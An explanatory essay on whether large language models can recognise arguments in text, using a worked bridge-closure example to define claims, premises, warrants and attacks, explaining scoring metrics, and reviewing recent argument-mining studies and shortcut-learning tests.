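# Whether large language models can recognise arguments in text, and how that differs from argumentative reasoning

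## What an argument is made of, and what recognising, reasoning and rating each ask

Argument recognition is the task of finding the arguments in a text, which means identifying the statements a writer is trying to establish, the statements given as reasons, and the links between them. When a program does this, computer scientists call it argument mining. Lawrence and Reed (2019), in *Argument Mining*, explain the need for it by comparing it with opinion mining, which can measure what people think of a product or policy but not why they think it. Doing the work by hand is slow. Robert Horn and his team spent more than 7,000 hours mapping a single debate, over whether computers can think.

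For a long time researchers split the job of recognising arguments in text into steps and built a separate program for each. *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) describes how recent systems combine the steps into one instruction to a large language model, a program such as GPT or Llama that learns to produce language from huge amounts of text.

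A program can sort an argument into its parts without following it. Following an argument also means seeing what the speaker left out, deciding whether the reasons are good enough and weighing them against replies, and a list of labelled sentences contains none of that. So if a language model finds the arguments in a text accurately, what does that tell us about whether it can reason about them or judge how good they are?

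### A passage about a bridge

Four sentences are enough to show the parts.

1. The council should close the old bridge.
2. Inspectors found cracks in two of its piers.
3. The bridge is painted green.
4. An engineer replied that the cracks are in the plaster facing, not the piers.

A claim, or conclusion, is a statement that someone argues for, such as sentence 1. A premise is a statement that someone offers as a reason for a claim, as sentence 2 is for sentence 1. Sentence 2 supports sentence 1 because, if true, it strengthens it. Attack is the opposite relation, in which one statement weakens another. The engineer's reply attacks sentence 2, since cracks in the plaster are not cracks in the piers. Sentence 3 is not part of the argument, because the colour of a bridge is no reason to close it or keep it open.

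The passage leaves out the assumption that cracked piers make a bridge unsafe. Without it, the inspectors' finding would not support the claim. An assumption that makes a premise count as a reason for a claim is called a warrant. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of argument also includes the backing for a warrant, qualifiers such as "probably", and rebuttals that state exceptions.

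An argument with an unstated premise, warrant or conclusion is an enthymeme. Speakers usually leave out what they think is obvious, but Lawrence and Reed note that some omit parts for rhetorical force or to hide a flaw. The bridge argument omits two things, since it also assumes that a council should close an unsafe bridge.

### Recognising the argument

Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, describe the usual three steps of recognition. A system picks out the statements that belong to an argument, sorts them into claims and premises, and works out how pairs of them relate. For the bridge passage, it should keep sentences 1, 2 and 4 and drop 3. It should label 1 a claim and 2 a premise, and report that 2 supports 1 and that 4 attacks 2.

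Sentence 4 denies the premise. The engineer disputes what the inspectors found and offers no view on what the council should do, so an answer that has sentence 4 attacking sentence 1 directly would be wrong. Lawrence and Reed take from the philosopher John Pollock a distinction between two other ways to attack an argument. A rebutting attack contradicts the conclusion, as in "The bridge is the only road to the hospital and must stay open". An undercutting attack disputes only the step from the premise to the conclusion, as in "Cracks this fine do not weaken a pier".

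Sentence 4 of the bridge passage is easy to misread because it reports what somebody said. In Lawrence and Reed's example, "Simon said this is a blue pen", a reply might dispute either that Simon said so or that the pen is blue. In sentence 4, the attack is in the words after "replied that". The fact that an engineer said them matters only later, when someone has to decide whether to believe the reply.

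Recognising an argument does not require judging whether it is good. Suppose a resident had written, "The council should close the old bridge because it is painted green." The green paint should be labelled as a premise supporting the claim because the resident offers it as a reason, even though it is a very bad one. In *Scientia Potentia Est*, a survey of computational work on argument, Lauscher, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2021) note that a word like "because" can show that an author means a premise to support a claim, even where the premise is irrelevant to it.

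### Reasoning about it

Lauscher and colleagues distinguish mining, which structures what the author has stated, from reasoning, which infers what the text does not contain. In the bridge passage, the warrant to infer is that cracked piers make a bridge unsafe.

Several warrants would connect sentence 2 to sentence 1, but some are less fair to the speaker than others. "Any crack in any structure makes it unsafe" is false, and stronger than the argument needs. A common rule for such cases, the principle of charity, favours the reading that makes the argument as credible as possible. According to *Informal Logic*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the study of everyday argument, the best way to apply the principle is often to add the weakest premise that still connects the stated ones to the conclusion.

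Tests of reasoning differ in how much of this work they leave to the model. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 46 tasks from 33 datasets. In one task, the model sees a claim and two candidate warrants and picks the right one. In others, it has to write the warrant itself. The benchmark's reasoning tasks also include some on fallacies, which are arguments that look sound but are not. In these, the model must name the error.

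Once the warrant is in place, the next step is to judge whether the premises support the conclusion. In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true, and no further information can change that. Many everyday arguments are what philosophers call defeasible, meaning that new information can weaken them even if their premises remain true. If workers had put steel props under both piers last week, for example, sentence 2 would still be true but the case for closing the bridge would be weaker.

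If the engineer's reply is right, sentence 2 is false and sentence 1 loses the only reason the passage gives for it. Sentence 1 might still be true for another reason, such as a rotten deck, but this argument would no longer establish it. To help decide whether to accept the reply, Lawrence and Reed reproduce a list of questions for arguments that rely on an expert's word, including whether the person is an expert in the relevant field, whether other experts agree and whether the assertion is based on evidence. The inspectors disagree with the engineer, and nothing in the passage shows that the engineer examined the cracks. A careful reader would conclude that sentence 1 is in doubt until somebody looks under the plaster.

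### Rating how good it is

Rating an argument means putting a value on it. In one ArgBench task the model labels an argument low, medium or high, and in another it picks the better of two arguments.

Informal logicians often judge an argument by whether its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to warrant it. The bridge argument does well on relevance, since the state of the piers bears directly on whether to close the bridge. The engineer's reply weakens it on acceptability. Sufficiency is doubtful even without the reply, because the inspectors' finding does not include the depth of the cracks.

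These criteria cover only the logic of an argument, which is one part of its quality. Lauscher and colleagues describe a widely used scheme that adds rhetoric, roughly how well the argument persuades its audience, and dialectic, roughly how much it helps settle the dispute. A speech that showed residents a photograph of the cracks might score high on rhetoric even if the cracks were not in the piers. A rating therefore has no single correct answer, unlike the question of whether sentence 2 supports sentence 1. The bridge argument deserves a low mark for logic because it leaves the engineer's reply unanswered, but two fair judges could still differ on its rhetoric and dialectic.

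### Where one ability stops and the next begins

Theorists do not agree on what an argument is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives two definitions. In the first, an argument is a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. In the second, it is the act of asserting premises and drawing a conclusion from them. The philosopher Ralph Johnson calls premises and a conclusion alone a "proto-argument", which becomes a full argument when it deals with objections. Sentences 1 and 2 would be only a proto-argument, since nobody has answered the engineer. Dataset builders also disagree, and Bhargava and colleagues found that what counts as a claim or a premise varies with the subject area.

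Theorists also disagree about whether recognition is a kind of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informal logic treats identifying the premises and conclusion as a first step in analysing a real argument, with assessment coming afterwards. On that view, recognition can count as the first stage of reasoning about an argument. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill defined reasoning more narrowly, writing that "to reason is simply to infer any assertion from assertions already admitted". By his definition, someone who labels sentence 2 a premise has not yet reasoned about the bridge.

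The bridge passage makes it hard to side wholly with either. It has no "because" or "therefore", so a reader most likely recognises sentence 2 as a reason for sentence 1 by drawing on the knowledge that cracked piers are dangerous, which is the warrant. Lauscher and colleagues concede that the people who label mining datasets may well use common sense and world knowledge in this way. A later version of Pietroń and colleagues' study, *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), goes further and lists identifying implicit premises as one of the requirements for classifying arguments.

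If that were always so, a good recognition score would be evidence of some reasoning. But a system could also produce the same label without considering safety, by linking the two sentences because both concern the same bridge and the word "should" often marks a claim.

### Keeping score

Most recognition tests compare a model's labels with labels from human annotators. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model found. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either is low.

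The simplest recognition task is to decide which of the four bridge sentences belong to the argument. The right answer is 1, 2 and 4. A model that labels every sentence "argument" has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/3 for that label, so its F1 is 0.86, which looks good. Its F1 for the label "not argument" is 0, because it never identifies sentence 3.

Macro F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, which for the lazy model is (0.86 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.43. Micro F1 pools the counts for all labels before computing the score. When every item gets exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, the share of correct answers, which is 0.75 for the lazy model.

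A second model that marked sentences 1 and 2 as argument but missed the engineer's reply would also get three of the four sentences right. Its F1 would be 0.80 for "argument" (precision 2/2, recall 2/3) and 0.67 for "not argument" (precision 1/2, recall 1/1), giving a macro F1 of 0.73.

| Sentences marked as argument | Accuracy and micro F1 | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0 |
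| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Kappa, in the last column, measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. It is (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement depends on how often each set uses each label. Three quarters of the correct labels are "argument", and the lazy model gives every sentence that label, so their expected agreement is 0.75. Their observed agreement is also 0.75, so kappa is 0. The second model gives each label to half the sentences, so its expected agreement is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5 and its kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.50.

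Chance level is the score that a method with no understanding of the task would reach, and it depends on the mix of labels. Pietroń and colleagues tested models on the UKP corpus, which contains sentences on eight disputed topics, such as abortion and nuclear energy, each labelled "for", "against" or "no argument". Guessing at random among the three labels would be right a third of the time, but always answering "no argument" would be right 56% of the time, because by their counts 13,786 of the 24,508 sentences carry that label. The macro F1 of that strategy would be only 0.24. On this corpus, a macro F1 of 0.60 would therefore be much better evidence of skill than an accuracy of 60%.

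Kappa is mainly used to measure how well annotators agree with each other. On a common scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement, from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. Pietroń and colleagues give 0.723 for the UKP corpus. Lawrence and Reed describe a set of German articles on education research where agreement on the relations between sentences reached at most 0.63. The annotators often disagreed there because a sentence had more than one correct reading. A model whose answer differs from the official label for such a sentence is not necessarily wrong.

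Scores also depend on how testers get the model to do the task. Prompting means giving a trained model a written instruction and taking its reply as the answer, without changing the model. A few-shot prompt includes some solved examples, and a zero-shot prompt includes none. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out steps before it answers. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on labelled examples.

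Ajjour and colleagues used all of these methods. Their few-shot prompts held four examples, enough on average for one per label, and their chain-of-thought prompts added an instruction to think step by step. For fine-tuning, they trained a model on all but one of the benchmark's tasks and tested it on the remaining one. The choice of method affects what a recognition score can mean. A model that answers the bridge question step by step may write that cracked piers are dangerous before it labels sentence 2 a premise, whereas a one-word zero-shot reply doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

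## Finding the parts of an argument and linking them

The bridge passage was easy to take apart because each numbered sentence held exactly one statement. Most writing isn't divided that way. For example, "The council should close the old bridge because inspectors found cracks in two of its piers" contains both a claim and a premise, joined by "because", which is part of neither. A program that starts from plain text has to find where each statement begins and ends before it can label or link the statements.

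Many tests do not require a model to divide text into the units of an argument. Caputo, Greco and La Cava (2026), in *Argument Component Segmentation with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, point out that most systems for telling claims from premises start from text that people have already divided. Such text is expensive to produce and rarely available outside research. A high score on these tests is evidence that a model can label well-chosen units, but not that it can find them itself.

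### Where a statement begins and ends

Annotators usually record the boundaries between units by giving every word one of three tags. B, for Beginning, goes on the first word of a unit, I, for Inside, goes on every later word of the unit, and O, for Outside, goes on words that belong to no unit. In the sentence above, "The" gets a B, the next six words get an I, "because" gets an O, "inspectors" gets a B and the last seven words get an I. Without the B tag, two premises with no words between them would look like one long premise. To record the type of each unit as well, annotators add it to the tag, as in "B-claim" or "I-premise".

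Suppose a program marks the claim correctly but starts the premise one word early, at "because". Exact-span scoring, the strictest method, counts a unit as correct only if its first and last words both match the annotators' choice. One of the program's two units is correct, and it has found one of the annotators' two, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. The error counts twice, because the program's version of the premise is a false alarm and the annotators' version is a miss. The F1 for links is 0 even if the program correctly makes the premise support the claim, because its version of the premise is not one of the annotators' units.

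The slip lowers the score less under other methods. When each word is scored separately, the program still has 14 of the 16 tags right. Caputo and colleagues also use an overlap score, which pairs each proposed unit with the annotators' closest unit and measures how many words the two share.

| Method | What has to match | Score for the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span, links | Both units at the ends of the link | 0 |
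| Exact span, units | First and last word of the unit | 0.50 |
| Word by word | The tag on each word | 0.88 |
| Overlap | As many words as possible | 0.97 |

Exact scoring avoids the need to decide how much overlap is enough, but it can give a worse program a higher score. A program that missed the cracks altogether and proposed only the claim would have a precision of 1/1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. That is higher than the F1 of the program that found the cracks but kept one word too many.

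Caputo and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to copy out a text and tag the start and end of every unit. They tested the models on two standard collections, 402 persuasive essays from a writing-feedback website and 659 abstracts of medical trials. On the essays, Mistral did best, with an F1 of 0.910 for the B, I and O tags. On the abstracts, the best scores were between 0.906 and 0.914. A program from 2019 had already reached 0.901 on the essays, so these results are only partly due to large language models.

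Llama's score on the essays depended heavily on how strictly boundaries were judged. It was 0.710 with all three tags, 0.857 when B and I counted as the same tag, and 0.906 by overlap. Caputo and colleagues examined the errors and found that the models tended to leave off uninformative opening words that the annotators had kept.

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the difference in scores. With only a written instruction, the same three models scored between 0.17 and 0.28 on the essays. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised the scores to between 0.34 and 0.42.

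The skill also transferred poorly between kinds of text. Models trained on essays scored between 0.68 and 0.79 on medical abstracts, but models trained on abstracts scored only 0.21 to 0.29 on essays. Caputo and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the technical vocabulary of the abstracts and to the richer, more explicit argument structure of the essays. A person who can pick out the reasons in a medical abstract can also do so in a student essay, so the models must have learned something narrower from the abstracts than a general grasp of what a reason is.

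### Cutting and labelling in one pass

A fine-tuned model can also split a text into parts and label them in one step. In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) trained models to reproduce a passage word for word with tags around each claim and premise. They used the persuasive essays, transcripts of US presidential debates from 1960 to 2016, and a small set of informal web texts about education. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that tags the words in a text but does not generate text.

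| Model | Essays | Presidential debates | Web texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| OPT (6.7 billion) | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| RoBERTa (0.1 billion) | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The figures are macro F1 over the word tags, which penalises boundary errors less than exact-span scoring does. Llama's 0.893 on the essays is slightly higher than the 0.886 that human annotators scored against one another, but Elguendouze and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is better than people. It learned to reproduce one fixed set of labels, so it can match them more closely than a second annotator who reads the essay afresh.

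Another reason to discount the 0.893 is that the strict scoring method compares only words the model copied exactly, leaving out any changed word and the words after it that no longer line up. Llama copied about 92% of the essay text exactly. When the researchers realigned its copy with the original and scored the rest as well, Llama's F1 dropped to 0.845. That is below the 0.867 that a 2017 program achieved with hand-built grammatical features, although Elguendouze and colleagues write that Llama beats the strongest earlier system under every scoring method.

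GPT-2's score hardly changed under the same correction. Its F1 was 0.841, less than half a percentage point behind Llama's. GPT-2 came out in 2019, five years before Llama 3, and has less than a fifth as many parameters. If finding the claims and premises in an essay demanded much reasoning, the newer and larger model should have outperformed it by more. More likely, even a modest model can learn the conventions of the genre from a few hundred annotated essays.

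Without fine-tuning, none of the three generative models scored above 0.23 on any of the collections. We can infer little from this about the strongest models of 2026, because Elguendouze and colleagues left out large systems such as GPT-5.5. They wanted to measure the effect of their training method, not of model size.

### Claim or premise

Classifying units is easier than finding their boundaries. Caputo and colleagues fine-tuned their three models to sort the units of the essays into premises, claims and major claims, which state the thesis of the whole essay. Macro F1 was 0.86 to 0.88 on units marked by annotators and 0.80 to 0.84 on units marked by a model. A 2022 system lost 13 points when it switched from the annotators' units to its own. On the medical abstracts, where the only choice is between claim and premise, scores stayed above 0.92 with either kind of unit. Small boundary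 errors, which sharply lower an exact-span score, do little harm here because a premise missing its first word is still recognisable as a premise.

Some of the remaining errors may be correct labels. *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study with the rewritten texts, describes cases in which the model's label arguably suits the context better than the annotators' label. The scoring counts all of these cases as errors.

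General chatbots used to struggle with even the simplest version of this step. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Computational Argumentation* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, November 2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, on samples of 500 items without giving it any solved examples. On one dataset, its accuracy at deciding whether a sentence was a claim was 72.0%, compared with 50.2% for random answers. On another, it was 55.8% against 48.0%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. On one test of whether a text supports or opposes a position, the model scored 33.8%, well below the 47.0% for random answers.

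### For, against or no argument

In a common test, the model gets a sentence or short text and a disputed topic, and decides whether the text argues for one side, argues for the other, or makes no argument. It does not have to divide the text into parts. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, the 2026 study by Pietroń and colleagues, covers ten models, from a Llama with one billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, none of them fine-tuned for the task. It uses the UKP corpus and Args.me, a collection of arguments from debate websites. Each model answered every item four times, once for each of four versions of the instruction. Two versions were long and two short, and two asked for an answer in words while the others asked for a single letter.

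The table gives accuracy in per cent, first as the average over the four prompts and then after a vote among the four answers. The bottom row, calculated from the study's label counts, is the accuracy of giving every item the same label.

| Model | UKP, average | UKP, vote | Args.me, average | Args.me, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 71.4 | 69.6 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 86.3 |
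| gpt-oss-120b | 77.2 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0 | 80.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| One label for everything | 56 | | 61 | |

The vote picks the most common of the four labels and breaks ties using the model's own estimates of its certainty. Voting raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points on UKP and 2.8 on Args.me, and put gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, ahead of GPT-5.2 on UKP. When the researchers instead weighted every vote by the certainty estimates, the gain on UKP shrank to 2.4 points, partly because one small Llama model often rated its certainty at zero even though its answers were better than chance.

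The gain from voting is useful in practice, but it also means that some answers depended on how the instruction was worded. A person who understood the sentence would rarely change their answer because the question was phrased differently.

Asking models to reason step by step had mixed results. Pietroń and colleagues tried this only on the Llama models, which lack a built-in reasoning mode. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 72.5% to 76.8% on UKP but fell from 80.8% to 76.6% on Args.me, where every other Llama model's score also fell.

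GPT-5.2 scored 91.9% on Args.me and 78.0% on UKP, but the two scores measure different things. The Args.me texts come from three debate websites, and each is already an argument for or against some conclusion. The test has no "no argument" option, so it measures only whether a model can identify a text's stance, which is whether the text is for or against something. A model could score 100% without being able to tell arguments from other text.

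UKP does require models to decide whether a sentence is an argument at all, and their most common error across all four prompts was to treat a sentence that the annotators had marked as neutral as an argument for or against. GPT-5.2 tended to do this more than gpt-oss-120b did. The direction of the error varied with the topic. Among the three models that the researchers studied most closely, 43.2% of all errors on the death penalty were neutral sentences that a model had read as opposition to it. On marijuana, the largest group of errors, 33.0%, consisted of neutral sentences read as support for legalisation. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that the models associate each topic with the position most common in their training data.

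One of their example sentences reports that the defects the US Supreme Court conceded in death-penalty laws in the early 1970s have barely changed under the newer rules. The annotators marked it "no argument" because they thought it only described a legal development. The model classified it as opposing the death penalty, as many readers would.

Other errors are harder to excuse. The most frequent kind involved sentences that concede one point and then make another, joined by a word such as "but" or "although". In one, a speaker professes strong support for the Second Amendment and then insists that something must be done to keep guns out of the wrong hands. The annotators counted this as an argument about gun access because of its second half, but gpt-oss-120b did not. Models also made errors on rhetorical questions, such as one asking why schools should force students into uniforms they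 dislike.

Gpt-oss-120b often labelled research findings "no argument", such as a study's finding that students at schools without uniforms rated themselves more highly. To read this as an argument against uniforms, a reader has to supply the warrant that a school policy should not lower students' opinion of themselves. GPT-5.2 rarely made this mistake. Its errors came more from long sentences with several steps, where it sometimes lost track of the main conclusion.

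Overdetection also occurs outside UKP. Guida, Otmakhova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Argument Mining*, gave four models more than 2,000 online comments on six topics, including abortion, gay marriage and the Obama presidency. The models had to decide whether a comment used a given argument from a list for its topic, such as "Abortion is a woman's right". The best macro F1 from prompting alone was 0.73, which GPT-4o reached with one solved example and Gemini 1.5 Flash with five. A fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 0.76. Always choosing the more common answer scored 0.44.

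About 66% of Gemini's errors were false alarms, in which the model identified an argument the comment did not make. The share rose to 76% for arguments against the topic. Guida and colleagues found many of the false alarms in angry or sarcastic comments. One comment called Obama another Hitler and complained that the media would not criticise him, and the model matched it to the argument that he was not eligible to lead. Accuracy also fell as comments grew longer. Anyone who used such a model to count the arguments in a public debate would overcount those in angry comments and misread many of the longer, more careful ones.

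Finding the passage that makes the argument was harder still. Guida and colleagues measured this with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. The fine-tuned Llama reached 0.54, and the best prompted model 0.51. These figures probably understate what the models can do. For the argument that gay people should have the same rights as straight people, the annotators had chosen a sentence about not telling others what to do. The model chose a different sentence from the same comment, about love being equal whoever the partners are. Both sentences express the argument, but the answer scored only 0.08 because they share so few words.

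### Support, attack or neither

Once a model knows that a comment uses an argument, it can tell very accurately whether the comment supports or disputes that argument. Guida and colleagues tested this on two topics, gay marriage and the words "under God" in the US Pledge of Allegiance. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.95 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.94, while always giving the more common answer scored 0.38. Both models date from 2024. Adding examples lowered scores in some cases, and GPT-4o fell to 0.78 with one example. When the models also had to distinguish open support or attack from the implied kind, the best combined score for the two topics was 0.59. Gemini often mistook implied attacks for open ones when the language was aggressive.

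The 0.95 score excludes the hardest cases. The annotators of these comments reached only moderate agreement, and the dataset's creators settled the labels by majority vote and dropped every case without a majority. The models also chose only between support and attack, because every pair in the test was already known to be related.

In real text, two units may also be unrelated, so "neither" becomes a third possible answer, and it is nearly always the right one. The persuasive essays contain about 15 units each. Any unit might support or attack any other, so an essay has 15 × 14 = 210 possible links. If every unit except the major claim linked to exactly one other, only 14 of these would exist. A medical abstract with six units has 30 possible links, of which perhaps five are real. Finding the real links is a much bigger task than choosing between support and attack for a pair already known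 to be linked.

### Whole arguments

A few researchers now ask language models to do all the steps and draw the result as a graph, with statements as points and support or attack as arrows between them. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini without fine-tuning. It sends the text to the model several times, asking first for a list of the units and then for the main conclusion. It then asks which other units support or attack that conclusion, and repeats the question for each unit it gets back until there are none left to place. The system never lets a unit support or attack a statement further down that unit's own branch, so no statement can end up supporting itself.

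The system did well on 42 short arguments, averaging 332 characters, from a textbook on argument analysis. In one, the conclusion is that thieves must have fled down a short corridor, because a guard in the long one saw nothing and was too professional to have been asleep. The system identified the main conclusion in 92.5% of cases and scored an F1 of 0.76 for finding the units, ignoring small differences in wording. It got 81% of the links right, although that figure leaves out arguments in which fewer than two units matched the textbook's diagram.

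Pirozelli and colleagues then ran a simpler version of the system on the standard collections, with exact-span scoring, and compared it with a 2022 program trained on annotated texts. In a second test, they gave their system the annotators' units, so it only had to label and link them. The figures are F1 scores in per cent.

| Text | System | Finding units | Finding links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | GPT system | 59.7 | 20.8 |
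| Medical abstracts | GPT system with the annotators' units | given | 51.5 |
| Medical abstracts | Trained program from 2022 | 70.9 | 39.7 |
| Persuasive essays | GPT system | 33.0 | 0.4 |
| Persuasive essays | GPT system with the annotators' units | given | 22.9 |
| Persuasive essays | Trained program from 2022 | 85.2 | 55.7 |

The system found almost none of the links in the essays, in large part because it drew the boundaries of statements in slightly different places from the annotators. When Pirozelli and colleagues counted a unit as found if it shared at least 60% of its characters with the annotators' version, F1 on the essays was around 0.82. It was still above 0.60 at 80% and collapsed only beyond 90%. The system was mostly finding the right statements, but, as in the bridge example, each misplaced boundary made every link attached to that statement count as wrong.

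Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that finding the units is the main bottleneck, and they present the 51.5 on the abstracts as an improvement of nearly 12 points over the 2022 program. That comparison favours their system, because it was given the correct units and the 2022 program had to find its own. On the essays, their system scored only 22.9 even with every unit supplied, less than half of what the 2022 program managed from plain text, which suggests that finding unit boundaries is not the only difficulty. Essays are longer than abstracts and offer many more possible links, and a model that judges one conclusion at a time can easily attach a premise to the wrong one. Some of the loss may also come from the annotators' conventions, which the 2022 program could learn from examples and the GPT system could not.

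Pirozelli and colleagues generated one set of graphs with each model and noticed that the structure could also change considerably from one run to the next. They suggest generating several graphs and keeping the most coherent. This resembles the voting that helped on UKP, but it requires a person or program to judge coherence.

### How far the annotators' disagreement limits the score

The rate at which people agree with each other is a fairer target than 100%, although a model trained on the labels could exceed it. Given the UKP corpus's mix of labels, the annotators' kappa of 0.723 corresponds to two sets of labels matching on roughly 84% of sentences. GPT-5.2's 78.0% is therefore about six points below human agreement, and gpt-oss-120b's 82.1% after voting is about two points below.

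Pietroń and colleagues checked this on a small scale, using the 442 of the 2,000 sentences on abortion where GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the official label. One annotator relabelled all 442 and judged 205 to be borderline, meaning that a reasonable person could have labelled them differently. The new label matched the model's answer in 87 cases, leaving 355, about 80% of the disagreements, as real mistakes by the model.

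If those 87 cases count as correct, the model's accuracy on the abortion sentences rises from about 78% to about 82%. The true figure could be lower, because nobody relabelled the sentences where the model agreed with the official label, and some of those labels may also be wrong. Pietroń and colleagues call the exercise a pilot and claim no statistical significance, but the result is consistent with the estimate from kappa. Disputed labels explain a modest part of the error on UKP, and the model's own mistakes explain most of the rest.

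Results are similar for dividing the essays into argument units and labelling them. Elguendouze and colleagues' corrected score of 0.845 is close to the human figure of 0.886, so there is little left to gain on the essays with those labels. The same method scored 0.56 on informal web texts, but that collection had only 733 units for training and testing.

Disagreement among annotators cannot explain the GPT system's poor results on links in long texts. The 2022 program was scored on the same essays and labels, and it found the links more than twice as well. If the labels were too inconsistent to predict, that program would have failed too.

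## How word cues can produce a high recognition score

A program that links sentence 2 of the bridge passage to sentence 1 because of the word "should" gets the same score as one that links them because cracked piers are dangerous. To tell the two programs apart, researchers must change the texts so that the programs would give different answers.

### When two rules earn the same score

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but failed when the grass was absent, because it had been relying on the grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from some hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and pneumonia rates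 differed between hospitals.

Standard testing misses such rules. Researchers usually shuffle labelled examples, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest, so the test examples contain the same patterns as the training examples, including accidental ones. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with pictures of stars and moons in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. A network could separate them by shape, size or position, and any of these rules would work on the standard test. When the researchers moved the shapes around, performance fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position.

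A program can score well at recognising arguments by spotting particular words. Suppose half of 100 sentences from a newspaper's letters page are arguments, and "because" or "should" occurs in 45 of the 50 arguments and 5 of the other 50 sentences. A program that labels a sentence an argument whenever it contains either word gets 90 right, for a macro F1 of 0.90. On 100 sentences from engineers' reports, also half arguments, the two words might occur in 10 of the arguments and 10 of the other sentences. The same program would then get 50 right, and its macro F1 would drop to 0.45. A careful reader might also score 0.90 on the letters, since annotators often disagree, so that score alone does not distinguish careful reading from word-spotting.

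Psychologists met this problem with animals. Rats in a maze once seemed to distinguish subtly different colours, but a control for smell showed that they were using the odour of the paint. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan wrote for such cases in 1903. They advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score, and add that larger datasets usually still contain shortcuts. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability, but it does not show that the ability is missing.

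### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested argument recognition in this way in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*. They reviewed 52 datasets published between 2008 and 2024 and kept 17 in which every sentence could be labelled either "argument" or "no argument". These 17 contain about 345,000 sentences from sources as varied as medical abstracts, student essays, company earnings calls and tweets. They drew 850 arguments and 850 other sentences from each dataset, and used 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. Because the labels were balanced, random guessing would score a macro F1 of about 0.50.

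The researchers tested four small language models that classify text rather than write it. RoBERTa, DistilBERT and BERT were general-purpose models, while WRAP had extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on unfamiliar topics. BERT had earlier beaten chance on a test of picking warrants by using the word "not" as a cue. The researchers trained each model on each of 17 datasets in turn and tested it on all 17, which gave 289 results per model. They repeated the experiment three times with different samples.

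The best of the four models scored 0.79 on average when tested on the dataset it was trained on. On other datasets, 97% of the scores were below 0.79, 62% were below 0.65 and 8% were below 0.50. These percentages include only the best model's score for each pair of training and test datasets, so a typical model did worse.

In a few cases, models scored well on a dataset they were not trained on. BERT trained on scientific abstracts about sustainable development scored 0.82 on medical abstracts. Models trained on the UKP corpus, which mixes text from many sources, scored above 0.75 on medical abstracts and on Wikipedia.

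Feger and colleagues looked for a possible shortcut by comparing the datasets' vocabularies. Sentences were similar across the datasets, averaging 21 words, nearly half of them function words such as "the", "is" and "because". The content words, such as "abortion" or "government", differed. Those in arguments and those in other sentences overlapped by only 19% on average, measured as the number of words two lists share divided by the number of different words in both lists together. This low overlap would let a model learn what a dataset's arguments are about instead of what makes them arguments.

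### Deleting half of every sentence

To check whether the models relied on content words, Feger and colleagues repeated the experiments after removing function words, punctuation and discourse markers (words such as "therefore" that show how statements connect). This removes about half of each sentence, leaving 17 of the 34 words in the bridge passage, for example.

| Original | After deletion |
|---|---|
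| The council should close the old bridge. | council close old bridge |
| Inspectors found cracks in two of its piers. | inspectors found cracks piers |
| The bridge is painted green. | bridge painted green |
| An engineer replied that the cracks are in the plaster facing, not the piers. | engineer replied cracks plaster facing piers |

The last row is affected most. Without "not", the remaining words could describe an engineer who found cracks in both the piers and the plaster, so a reader could no longer tell that the reply attacks sentence 2.

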